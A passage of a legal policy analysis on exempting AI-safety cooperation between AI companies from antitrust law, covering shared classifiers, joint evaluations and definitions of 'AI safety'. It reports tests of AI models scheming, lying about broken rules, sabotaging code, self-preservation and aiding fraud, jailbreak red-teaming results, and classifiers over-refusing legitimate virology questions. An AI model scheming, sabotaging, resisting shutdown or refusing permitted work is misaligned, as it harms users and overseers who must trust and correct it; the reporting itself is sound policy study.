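Supporters of the misinformation statute can reasonably reply that an exemption forces nobody to do anything. It removes a legal obstacle, and companies that dislike it can ignore it and stay in the same position as before. Lloyd's, by contrast, had broken insurance law, and the regulator was offering to overlook some of the violations.

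That distinction matters, but it holds only if companies have nothing to fear. If an official could end a case like the subscribers' suit over the alleged slowdown pact by approving an existing agreement, the approval might be worth billions of dollars. Offering it in return for a stricter rule on election claims would look a lot like the offer to Lloyd's.

The Supreme Court has also applied constitutional limits where the law only gave permission. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railroads to test some workers for drugs. The Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests, and sought access to the results. A statute that overrode state antitrust law and had an official recommend content rules would share the first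 two features.

*Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC* (1996) shows that Congress can violate the First Amendment by giving private companies the power to suppress speech. The law in that case allowed, but did not require, cable companies to refuse sexual programs on channels they had to open to others. The Court upheld this permission for channels leased to outsiders but struck down a similar one for public access channels. The case is an imperfect analogy for government-supervised coordination because it involved programs that the companies otherwise had to carry.

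Courts have also struck down selective exemptions. Congress banned most automated calls to cell phones but later exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated political calls argued that the exemption favored speech on one subject over speech on another. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed but struck down only the exemption, so the consultants still could not make the calls. Similarly, if a company sued because an official had rejected its agreement, a court might rule for the company but remove its rivals' protection instead of extending that protection to the company.

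The weapons statute also lifts a burden selectively, but it has a much better justification and does not need an official to settle political arguments. Congress could try to save the other statute by removing the official and exempting every agreement on what chatbots may discuss, whatever the subject or opinion. That would remove most of the viewpoint problem, but it would also let the leading companies agree to suppress any opinion they chose, including criticism of themselves. Customers who wanted to hear that opinion would have no antitrust claim.

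## Safeguards that serve both catastrophic and ordinary purposes

Many of the safeguards that AI companies rely on are dual-purpose, meaning that they reduce both catastrophic and ordinary harms. Engineers often use the same software for preventing weapons misuse and preventing hate speech, so a statute that exempts only the first would require companies to separate the two. How hard that is depends on what the companies share. Their tools are mostly general, but the rules they write and the test results they record usually concern a particular harm.

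### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier is a separate AI system, usually a small one, that checks what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. It scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the developer blocks anything that scores too high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Staff first write one list of what is permitted and another of what is forbidden. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model then writes sample requests and answers for both lists, and the classifier learns from them to tell permitted text from forbidden text.

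Anthropic's classifiers work fairly well. The company invited 405 people to try to defeat an early version, and in more than 3,000 hours nobody found a method that reliably produced detailed answers to its ten weapons questions. With a later version, the system refused over 95% of automated attempts to trick it, compared with 14% without classifiers. That version also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

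Little in this procedure is specific to weapons. Staff could write rules about hate speech and repeat the other steps. A newer kind of classifier doesn't even need retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a free model that takes a written policy along with the text to classify. A gaming forum could supply a policy on cheating, and a shopping site could supply one on fake reviews. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool to review material on biology and self-harm.

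This generality helps a narrow statute in one respect, because companies can share the software without sharing a content standard. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* stresses that organizations can use OpenAI's tool without adopting OpenAI's rules. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still do better than the general tool. Companies working on weapons safeguards would therefore want to exchange examples and rules as well, which a narrow list would easily cover.

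Even a rule written only for weapons affects other uses of AI. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 and diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Dangerous biology is hard to separate from useful biology, since a scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that new rules cut these diversions by about 85%, but the classifier still diverts research questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. A limit on toxicology could hinder an ordinary poisoner as well as a terrorist, but it also slows legitimate drug researchers.

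### Training data, accounts and failure reports

Developers can also remove documents before a model learns from them. OpenAI filters its training data partly to reduce personal information, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The same step could remove papers on making viruses more dangerous. Filtering separates harms by topic better than most safeguards, because a list of virology papers has almost nothing to do with privacy or hate speech.

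Training data chosen to prevent loss of control may also reduce ordinary harms. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained fairly small models on different amounts of text about how AI behaves. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect remained after later training. If two companies shared such documents to make their models less likely to resist shutdown, they might also make the models less likely to mislead customers.

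Monitoring accounts can reveal patterns that no single request shows. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It has promised not to use the data for training or anything unrelated to safety. OpenAI combines warning signs from several conversations to help its model detect possible violence or self-harm. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

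A company that finds serious abuse can ban the account. A ban is the least selective of these safeguards because the customer loses every use of the product. Someone banned for seeking help with nerve gas also can't use the chatbot to write scam emails or a job application.

Reports of safeguard failures are harder to classify because many weaknesses aren't tied to one subject. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra's resistance to manipulation with prompts on biology, cybersecurity and violence, and it tries to fix the underlying weakness rather than each forbidden answer. When testers get a model to break its rules, they can record what happened, which models have the weakness and how serious it is, and another developer can then check its own products. A report of a weakness that testers found by asking about explosives might therefore help another company protect children.

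To decide whether such a report concerns weapons, a judge applying a narrow statute would have to choose between looking at what the tester asked and looking at what an attacker could ask next. The Schiff–Banks bill is fairly broad here, protecting the exchange of information "relating to" a covered risk. That probably includes a weakness that could let an attacker get help with weapons, even if the tester found it while asking about something else.

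### The 2025 joint evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to make such distinctions when they tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025. Both relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered, and then each ran its own tests. OpenAI (2025) examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) summarizes both companies' tests. The last column below sorts the tests by the harm they mainly concern.

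| Test | Run by | What it measured | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | OpenAI | Whether a model breaks a rule to reach a goal, then lies about it | Catastrophic |
| Sabotage and self-preservation | Anthropic | Whether a model undermines its task or protects itself | Catastrophic |
| Cooperation with misuse | Anthropic | Whether a model helps with requests ranging from drug synthesis to biological weapons | Both |
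| Jailbreaking | OpenAI | Whether a model can be tricked into forbidden answers | Both |
| Instruction hierarchy | OpenAI | Whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's | Both |
| Hallucination | OpenAI | Whether a model invents facts | Ordinary |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Whether a model flatters users who are wrong | Ordinary |
| Whistleblowing, bizarre behavior, spirituality | Anthropic | How a model acts in unusual situations | Mostly ordinary |

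The sorting is debatable in places. Scheming could also cause ordinary damage. One of OpenAI's 13 scenarios involved a false claim to have finished a programming job. The jailbreaking test used 60 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and the published examples include promoting racism and hiding a filthy kitchen from a health inspector. Neither is a catastrophe, but a model that can be jailbroken on those subjects may also be jailbroken on worse ones. OpenAI linked Anthropic's misuse tests to its own work on hate speech and illicit advice.

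The companies learned useful information about both kinds of harm. None of the models looked seriously misaligned, according to Techzine, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. On the hallucination tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. That result matters to customers choosing a chatbot, so it is commercial as well as safety information.

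Later tests have also mixed catastrophic and ordinary risks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that some advanced models sabotaged code and others assisted fraud. Anthropic has released Bloom, a tool that writes tests for whatever behavior a researcher chooses. Its first benchmarks cover long-running sabotage and encouraging a user's delusions.

Developers separate safety test results by subject when they publish them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 puts biological weapons and AI autonomy in one chapter and cybersecurity in another. Child safety, self-harm, political bias and election integrity are together in a third chapter. Two companies could exchange the first two chapters under a narrow exemption and leave the third to ordinary antitrust law. Some tests would still be hard to classify. The same document reports tests of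 whether AI agents can run influence campaigns, which a hostile government or a local candidate could use.

The joint evaluation went ahead without an exemption, and nobody appears to have sued over it. A narrow statute that left out hallucination and sycophancy therefore probably would not have stopped it, though cautious lawyers might have asked to split it into two projects.

### Six agreements under three definitions

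Suppose Congress is choosing among three statutes with the same conditions, all taken from the Schiff–Banks bill. The first lists only weapons, severe cyberattacks and loss of control. The second uses the bill's six risks. The widest adds bias, elections, hate speech and other everyday harms. The table shows which of six agreements between leading AI companies each statute would protect.

| Agreement | Catastrophic list | Schiff–Banks bill | Wide definition |
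|---|---|---|---|
| Share a weapons classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extend the classifier to hate speech | Weapons part at most | Weapons part at most | Yes |
| Share a list of banned accounts | Only bans over a listed danger | Also bans over distillation for a covered nation | Bans over nearly any abuse |
| Delay a release together | If a listed danger is the reason | Also if foreign distillation is the reason | For nearly any harm |
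| Adopt a common rule on election answers | No | No | Yes |
| Adopt a common test for bias | No | No | Yes |

The bill clearly covers sharing the weapons classifier, since it counts software as protected "assistance". But Fable 5's classifiers detect distillation as well as dangerous biology and hacking. If Anthropic gave Google the whole set, the bill would cover all of it, whereas a list limited to catastrophic risks would not clearly cover the part that detects distillation.

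For the hate speech extension, the companies can probably already share software lawfully. But only the wide definition would protect a promise to use the same rules, such as having every chatbot refuse the same jokes, because that is a content standard.

Whether the bill protects sharing a list of banned accounts depends on what the companies do with it. OpenAI could tell Google whom it had banned for seeking help with a weapon. The sharing provision would not let the two companies boycott that customer, though they might try to present a joint ban as a limit on the "use" of AI. Under a wide definition of AI safety, the list could also include people banned for harassment or rude messages, who pose much less danger.

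A joint delay has the most side effects because it withholds the entire product. If companies hold back a model that helps with biological weapons, they also hold back its biased answers, programming skill and medical advice. Widening the definition therefore matters most for joint delays, since it gives companies more pretexts for them.

The narrow and wide statutes differ most clearly on the common rule for election answers. The rule would remove differences that customers may value. Researchers wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that made an AI model choose between competing principles. Anthropic reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them.

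Leaving out the bias test would do less harm, because companies can probably publish a voluntary test without an exemption. The word "bias" is also a poor guide to the danger. One of Bloom's benchmarks measures a model's bias in favor of itself, which could weaken human oversight if a company uses one AI model to check another. A test for that bias might well fit the bill's clause on oversight, but a test of whether a hiring model favors men would not.

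### How the exclusive-purpose test treats side benefits

A weapons classifier that happens to stop an ordinary poisoner should pass the bill's "exclusive purpose" test. The test concerns the companies' reasons for acting, so a benefit they didn't seek doesn't count as a purpose.

Deliberately adding material for other purposes is riskier, because the bill allows only an insubstantial part of the "relevant action" to serve them. Suppose OpenAI sends Google one file with 95 rules about weapons and five about hate speech. If the "relevant action" is sending the whole file, a judge might call the five rules insubstantial and protect everything. If the file instead had 60 rules about weapons and 40 about hate speech, the companies could lose protection even for the weapons rules. The bill gives no percentage, and a judge might give more weight to five rules if they changed every user's experience.

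Tax law uses similar words. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), an organization claimed a tax exemption for groups operating "exclusively" for educational and similar purposes. It taught the public to avoid fraud, but it also promoted a profitable business community. The Supreme Court ruled that one noneducational purpose, "if substantial in nature, will destroy the exemption", however important the educational work was. A judge might read the AI bill the same way, and companies whose safety work also protects their sales could then lose antitrust protection.

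The companies could reduce the danger by sending the weapons rules and the hate speech rules under separate agreements. The hate speech exchange would then have no protection, but it would not endanger the weapons exchange. Separation is simple enough for files and test results, but much harder for a monitoring team that looks for terrorists, scammers and distillers in the same traffic.

Work to reduce false alarms poses a less obvious problem. Two developers might pool harmless biology questions so that their classifiers stop blocking nurses. That would make both products more attractive, and a plaintiff could call it joint product development presented as safety work. The companies could reasonably answer that a classifier needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones, and that a developer is more likely to weaken a safeguard if it annoys too many customers, but they would have to prove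 these claims.

The test would probably work where safety and rivalry are harder to separate. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that the model would secretly give less help with some work on developing advanced AI. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Willison (2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's stated reason, which was concern about speeding up AI development as a whole. After researchers protested, Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction, and users now see when a weaker model takes over.

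A commentary on the launch, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts Anthropic's right to impose such a limit but notes that people could see it as a competitive move. Acting alone, Anthropic can refuse to help its rivals. If it and OpenAI agreed to refuse, they could cite the bill's clause on self-improving AI. But they would also deny smaller developers a tool for building competing models, and they would have trouble proving that this was only an insubstantial part of their purpose.

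### Drafting by risk, by activity or by information

A statute that defines its scope by risk matches the reason for having an exemption. Voters may accept a cartel that prevents an epidemic, and they would want a judge to check that prevention was its real purpose. But general tools, banned accounts and failure reports don't belong to a single risk, so engineers doing harmless work would have to explain which danger they had in mind. A list of risks also doesn't restrict methods, so unless Congress adds limits, the statute protects a boycott as much as a warning if both concern weapons.

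Congress could instead list protected activities, such as testing another company's models, lending safeguard software and reporting failures, regardless of the harm they address. The whole joint evaluation would qualify, including the hallucination tests, and nobody would have to sort the results first. But companies can do the same thing for very different reasons. They might delay a release because of a frightening test result or because of disappointing sales. Including delays in the list would protect both, but omitting them would leave the weapons agreement unprotected, and it needs an exemption much more than the joint evaluation did.

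A third approach would list the types of information companies could exchange. It would allow test results, failure reports and classifier software, but not prices, costs or release dates. A judge could check compliance by reading what the companies sent, without guessing at their motives. But companies can use the same information in different ways. A list of accounts may serve as a warning or a blacklist. A classifier's written rules both instruct software and set a content standard, so OpenAI could send Google its policy on election answers and call it a technical file. The statutory list would also become outdated quickly, as the 2015 cybersecurity law did when distillation appeared, and it wouldn't cover any agreement to act.

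The Schiff–Banks bill combines all three approaches. It applies one list of risks to everything, separates sharing from delaying, and keeps price and cost information out of the sharing provision. Congress could instead drop the list of risks for exchanges of software, test results and failure reports, and keep it for joint delays and other limits on products. Engineers could then share a general-purpose classifier or a failure report without first deciding which harm it concerned. But companies could still exchange drafts of their election rules until the drafts matched, without signing an agreement, so the sharing provision would have to exclude rules about lawful speech.

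## How governments and industry bodies define AI safety

Congress could rely on others' definitions of AI safety instead of writing its own list of risks. The statute could use the phrase "AI safety" and leave judges to decide what specialists mean by it, or it could exempt work that falls within an established body's remit. The obvious candidates are the government testing institutes in Britain and the United States and a few industry groups. But both governments have removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and the industry groups disagree about what the term covers.

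### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control. It also focused partly on social harms such as misinformation and bias, according to Meyer (2025). On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Other programs in the same department, including one that supports work against discrimination by AI systems, would take over those issues.

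The new remit still goes well beyond catastrophes. Kyle included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. If Congress used this remit to define AI safety, the statute would protect a joint rule among AI companies against letting their models write scam emails, which the Schiff–Banks bill would not.

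The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change". Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" by the announcement.

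The institute's later research suggests that Kyle was largely right. In December 2025 its researchers and several academics published an experiment in *Science* in which they used 19 language models to try to change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people, and checked how accurate the models' claims were. Some of this work may have begun before the renaming. Its subject is close to that of the election agreement. A judge who relied on the institute's stated remit would probably exclude that agreement, while one who looked at its research might not.

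### The American institute

The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023. Its job was to understand AI's risks and advise on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The original plan also included standards for showing whether AI had made a picture or video.

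Before NIST renamed the institute, it changed its instructions to the institute's research partners, a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent them a revised agreement. The old one encouraged work on labeling AI-made content and on addressing discrimination by AI models based on race, gender, age or wealth. The new one omitted those tasks and the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

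If a statute had protected work on "bias" as NIST described it to its partners, its coverage would have changed between January and April 2025 without a vote in Congress. In January, a joint test for racial discrimination in hiring software would have qualified easily. By April, that test's protection would have been doubtful, and a joint test for political slant in chatbots would have been a better fit.

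The AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a plan that kept the word "safety". An early draft of the announcement left the office's responsibilities largely unchanged. The name is therefore poor evidence of what the office was going to do.

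The center's list of duties is better evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and check foreign systems for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence". The list does not include discrimination, the labeling of AI-made content or loss of human control.

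The tests changed less than the description of the center's work. In late 2024, the old institute and its British counterpart examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, mainly for their skills in biology, hacking and programming. The center still tests for dangerous skills, but it now also compares American models with Chinese ones. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models in the comparison. The center was still studying misinformation, but now as a question of foreign influence.

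MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group ARI, welcomed the renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) instead saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. The tests for dangerous capabilities have mostly continued, as MacKenzie suggests, but the government's reasons for wanting them have mostly shifted in the way Carvao describes.

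The center is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. An exemption that borrowed the center's remit would include these goals. Two companies that agreed on a technical standard designed to keep out a European rival could then argue that their agreement served the center's aims.

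### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have the center measure risks to "economic security" as well as national security. The Schiff–Banks bill's sponsors removed a similar phrase from their clause on infrastructure. The House bill would also let the center's director decide which advanced systems to test, by defining "covered frontier system" and updating the definition "as the Director determines appropriate". That discretion is sensible for a testing office with no power to regulate, but if an antitrust exemption depended on the same definition,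 the director could decide which companies' agreements were legal.

On 29 September President Trump then ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order does not change existing statutes and that the new term covers everything in one existing legal definition of AI. The center became CAISSI, but its duties hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists them in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

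The substance of the legal definition may also change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one. That period ended in late November, and no draft appears to have become public by early December.

The center's independence is also in question. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring the center more attention and money, while critics fear the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings.

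The center still publishes some work. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its user. The halt may therefore affect reports on particular models more than general guidance. Companies relying on a borrowed remit would still have the center's methods but might not know which current models it considered dangerous.

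### What a judge would make of "AI safety"

If Congress used "AI safety" without defining it, a judge would ask what the phrase ordinarily meant when the statute passed. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges do not have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so NIST's usage would be evidence of the meaning but would not settle it.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which means preventing harm in general, from security, which often implies an attacker. By that definition, a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine is unsafe even if nobody has attacked it. Many researchers use "AI safety" more narrowly, for work on catastrophes and loss of control. Lawyers for the companies and for customers suing them could find respectable support for either meaning.

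In the Miami Herald opinion article *From oversight to coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gregory argues that government contracts and policy documents have changed the meaning of "safety" from protecting the public to keeping AI controllable by the state. The article relies heavily on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the two meanings can conflict. If several military suppliers agreed to remove the same restrictions on surveillance, the Pentagon might say their models had become more controllable, while the people under surveillance would probably not consider them safer.

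### Three industry remits

Industry groups usually describe their work in more technical detail than governments do. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on the most advanced models. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that six technology companies founded in 2016, writes voluntary guidance on AI's effects on society. MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI, also tests how chatbots respond to harmful requests.

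| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | More than 100 companies, nonprofits, universities and news organizations | More than 100 chip makers, AI companies, universities and others |
| Who sets the remit | A board of the member companies | A board with company and nonprofit members | A board and technical working groups |
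| Stated remit | Safety and security of the most advanced models | AI that benefits people and society, including fairness, jobs and trustworthy media | Measuring and improving AI's accuracy, safety, speed and efficiency |
| Weapons agreement | Covered | Probably covered | Covered by subject |
| Election agreement | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Partly covered |

The last two rows assume that Congress exempted any agreement on a subject within the group's remit. None of the three groups has asked for such broad power, and most of their work is research, guidance and tests that companies can ignore.

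The Forum's remit is the closest to a catastrophic-risk exemption, but it used to be broader. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, its aims included helping to develop AI for detecting cancer early and dealing with climate change, which are worthy projects but also products. The Forum has since concentrated on severe risks, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

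In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to tell each other about ways of defeating a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous new abilities. The agreement would be a fairly good starting point for a statute protecting such warnings, but a poor basis for exempting a joint pause, because it concerns sharing information and does not settle when companies should withhold a product. Its categories are also quite broad, since ways of defeating safeguards include jailbreaks on any topic.

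MLCommons has the most specific list. The first full version of its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests twelve kinds of hazard:

- violent crimes
- nonviolent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and nuclear ones
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- defamation
- invasion of privacy
- violation of intellectual property
- sexual content
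- specialized advice on elections, finance, health or law

If Congress copied AILuminate's categories, companies could agree on when every chatbot must refuse to quote a song or discuss a tax shelter. But the categories don't cover a model that escapes human control or improves itself, because AILuminate tests what a chatbot answers rather than what an AI agent does. An exemption based on them would cover a very broad range of content but leave out one of the main reasons people want an exemption.

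AILuminate's categories fit one part of the election agreement better than the other. Refusing to repeat false claims about voting could count as a rule on election advice, but refusing to make pictures of candidates is harder to place in a category unless the pictures are defamatory or sexual.

The hazard categories in the MLCommons benchmark have already changed once. A trial version from April 2024 listed thirteen hazards, with elections as a separate item, and tested for only seven of them. MLCommons also renamed its AI safety working group the AI Risk and Reliability group. The engineers probably had good technical reasons for both changes, but the meaning of a statute that referred to "the hazards in the MLCommons benchmark" would have changed when the list did.

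### The case for borrowing an industry remit

People who build and test models are more likely than legislators to write definitions that engineers can use. The first version of the AILuminate test had about 24,000 prompts, half of them secret so that developers could not train their models on them. A model earned the top grade if fewer than one in a thousand of its answers broke the rules. Companies using the test could disagree about whether the rules were wise, but they would have much less room to disagree about whether a model had followed them.

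Governments often borrow private standards because few legislators could write competent technical rules themselves. Most American states base their electrical wiring rules on the National Electrical Code, which a private nonprofit, the National Fire Protection Association, revises every three years. Legislators are probably no better at deciding how to test an AI model on virology than at specifying the thickness of a cable.

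Borrowing the Forum's categories would also save time. Its members have already agreed on what they want to warn each other about, so an exemption for those subjects could take effect without a long argument over definitions. Congress could adopt a dated copy of the categories so that it would not have to accept every later revision. Federal agencies that write a private standard into a regulation may likewise adopt only a particular edition, and they need a new rule to adopt the next one.

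### The case against it

The electrical code also shows how companies can misuse a private standard that governments adopt. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit would have lost business to the cheaper plastic, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law, even though many governments turned the code into law.

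AI companies would have less need to pack a meeting with supporters, because the Forum's six members already control its board. Those members include several of the companies most likely to use an antitrust exemption. If a statute protected agreements within the Forum's remit, these companies could widen their own protection by revising the remit, much as GIFCT widened its definition of terrorist content. If a customer later sued them, they could rely on a definition they had written themselves.

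Companies outside the Forum would have little say in how it defines AI safety. According to Just Security, its members do not include SpaceXAI or any startups or smaller companies. If the Forum defined openly published models as a safety risk, a small developer's largest competitors would be allowed to act together against its main product.

The Partnership on AI reduces this danger by giving nonprofits seats on its board. But members can leave, as the digital rights group Access Now did in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change the companies' behavior. A statute that relied on the partnership's balance between nonprofits and companies would need to provide for nonprofits leaving.

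An exemption that automatically adopted the Forum's future definitions of AI safety may also raise a constitutional problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the company only advised and a federal agency made the decisions. The exemption would look more like the coal law. The comparison is imperfect because an exemption does not order rival companies to do anything, but it does take away their customers' right to sue.

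A dated edition would solve most of the constitutional difficulty and stop the companies from changing the scope later. The companies would still have written the original text, so Congress would need to check each item for commercial advantage. That would take much of the work of writing its own list.

### How the Schiff–Banks bill limits self-definition

The six "security risks" in the Schiff–Banks bill do not depend on the remit of NIST, the Forum or any other body. The Forum's members would gain no new protection under the bill if the Forum started a project on election misinformation, or if NIST renamed its center again or restored its earlier work on fairness.

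The word "security" by itself does little to limit an antitrust exemption. Britain's AI Security Institute studies fraud, and a company could describe almost any unwanted answer from its model as a security failure. Companies could not define the exemption themselves because Congress would write the list of what it covers, and only Congress could add to that list.

The label could still matter in a borderline case. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under a law against chemical weapons after she spread irritating chemicals on a doorknob and other surfaces to hurt her husband's lover. The law defined a chemical weapon broadly enough to cover this, but the Supreme Court read the definition partly in light of the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and threw out the conviction. A judge might similarly doubt that a chatbot that ignores its developer's style rules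 is a "security risk", even if it technically reduces the developer's control. The same reasoning could hurt companies worried about a model that resists shutdown without any outside attacker, though the bill's clause on oversight covers that case fairly plainly.

The definitions of AI and "covered nation" in the U.S. Senate text come from other statutes. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a law referring to a specific section of another law normally adopts that section as it stood when the referring law was enacted. If Congress later changed either definition for military purposes, the antitrust exemption would probably keep the old one. The president's order on "Super Intelligence" would not change the exemption's definitions either.

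Companies would still have some freedom to define their own exemption, because the Forum's members could choose their own test for weapons risks and cite a failed result to justify a joint delay. But they would have to prove that the result showed a covered risk, and a customer suing them could bring experts to challenge the test. NIST's guide to measuring uplift could help a judge choose between the experts. The Forum's test would be evidence, but if a statute borrowed the Forum's remit, the Forum's opinion could be decisive.
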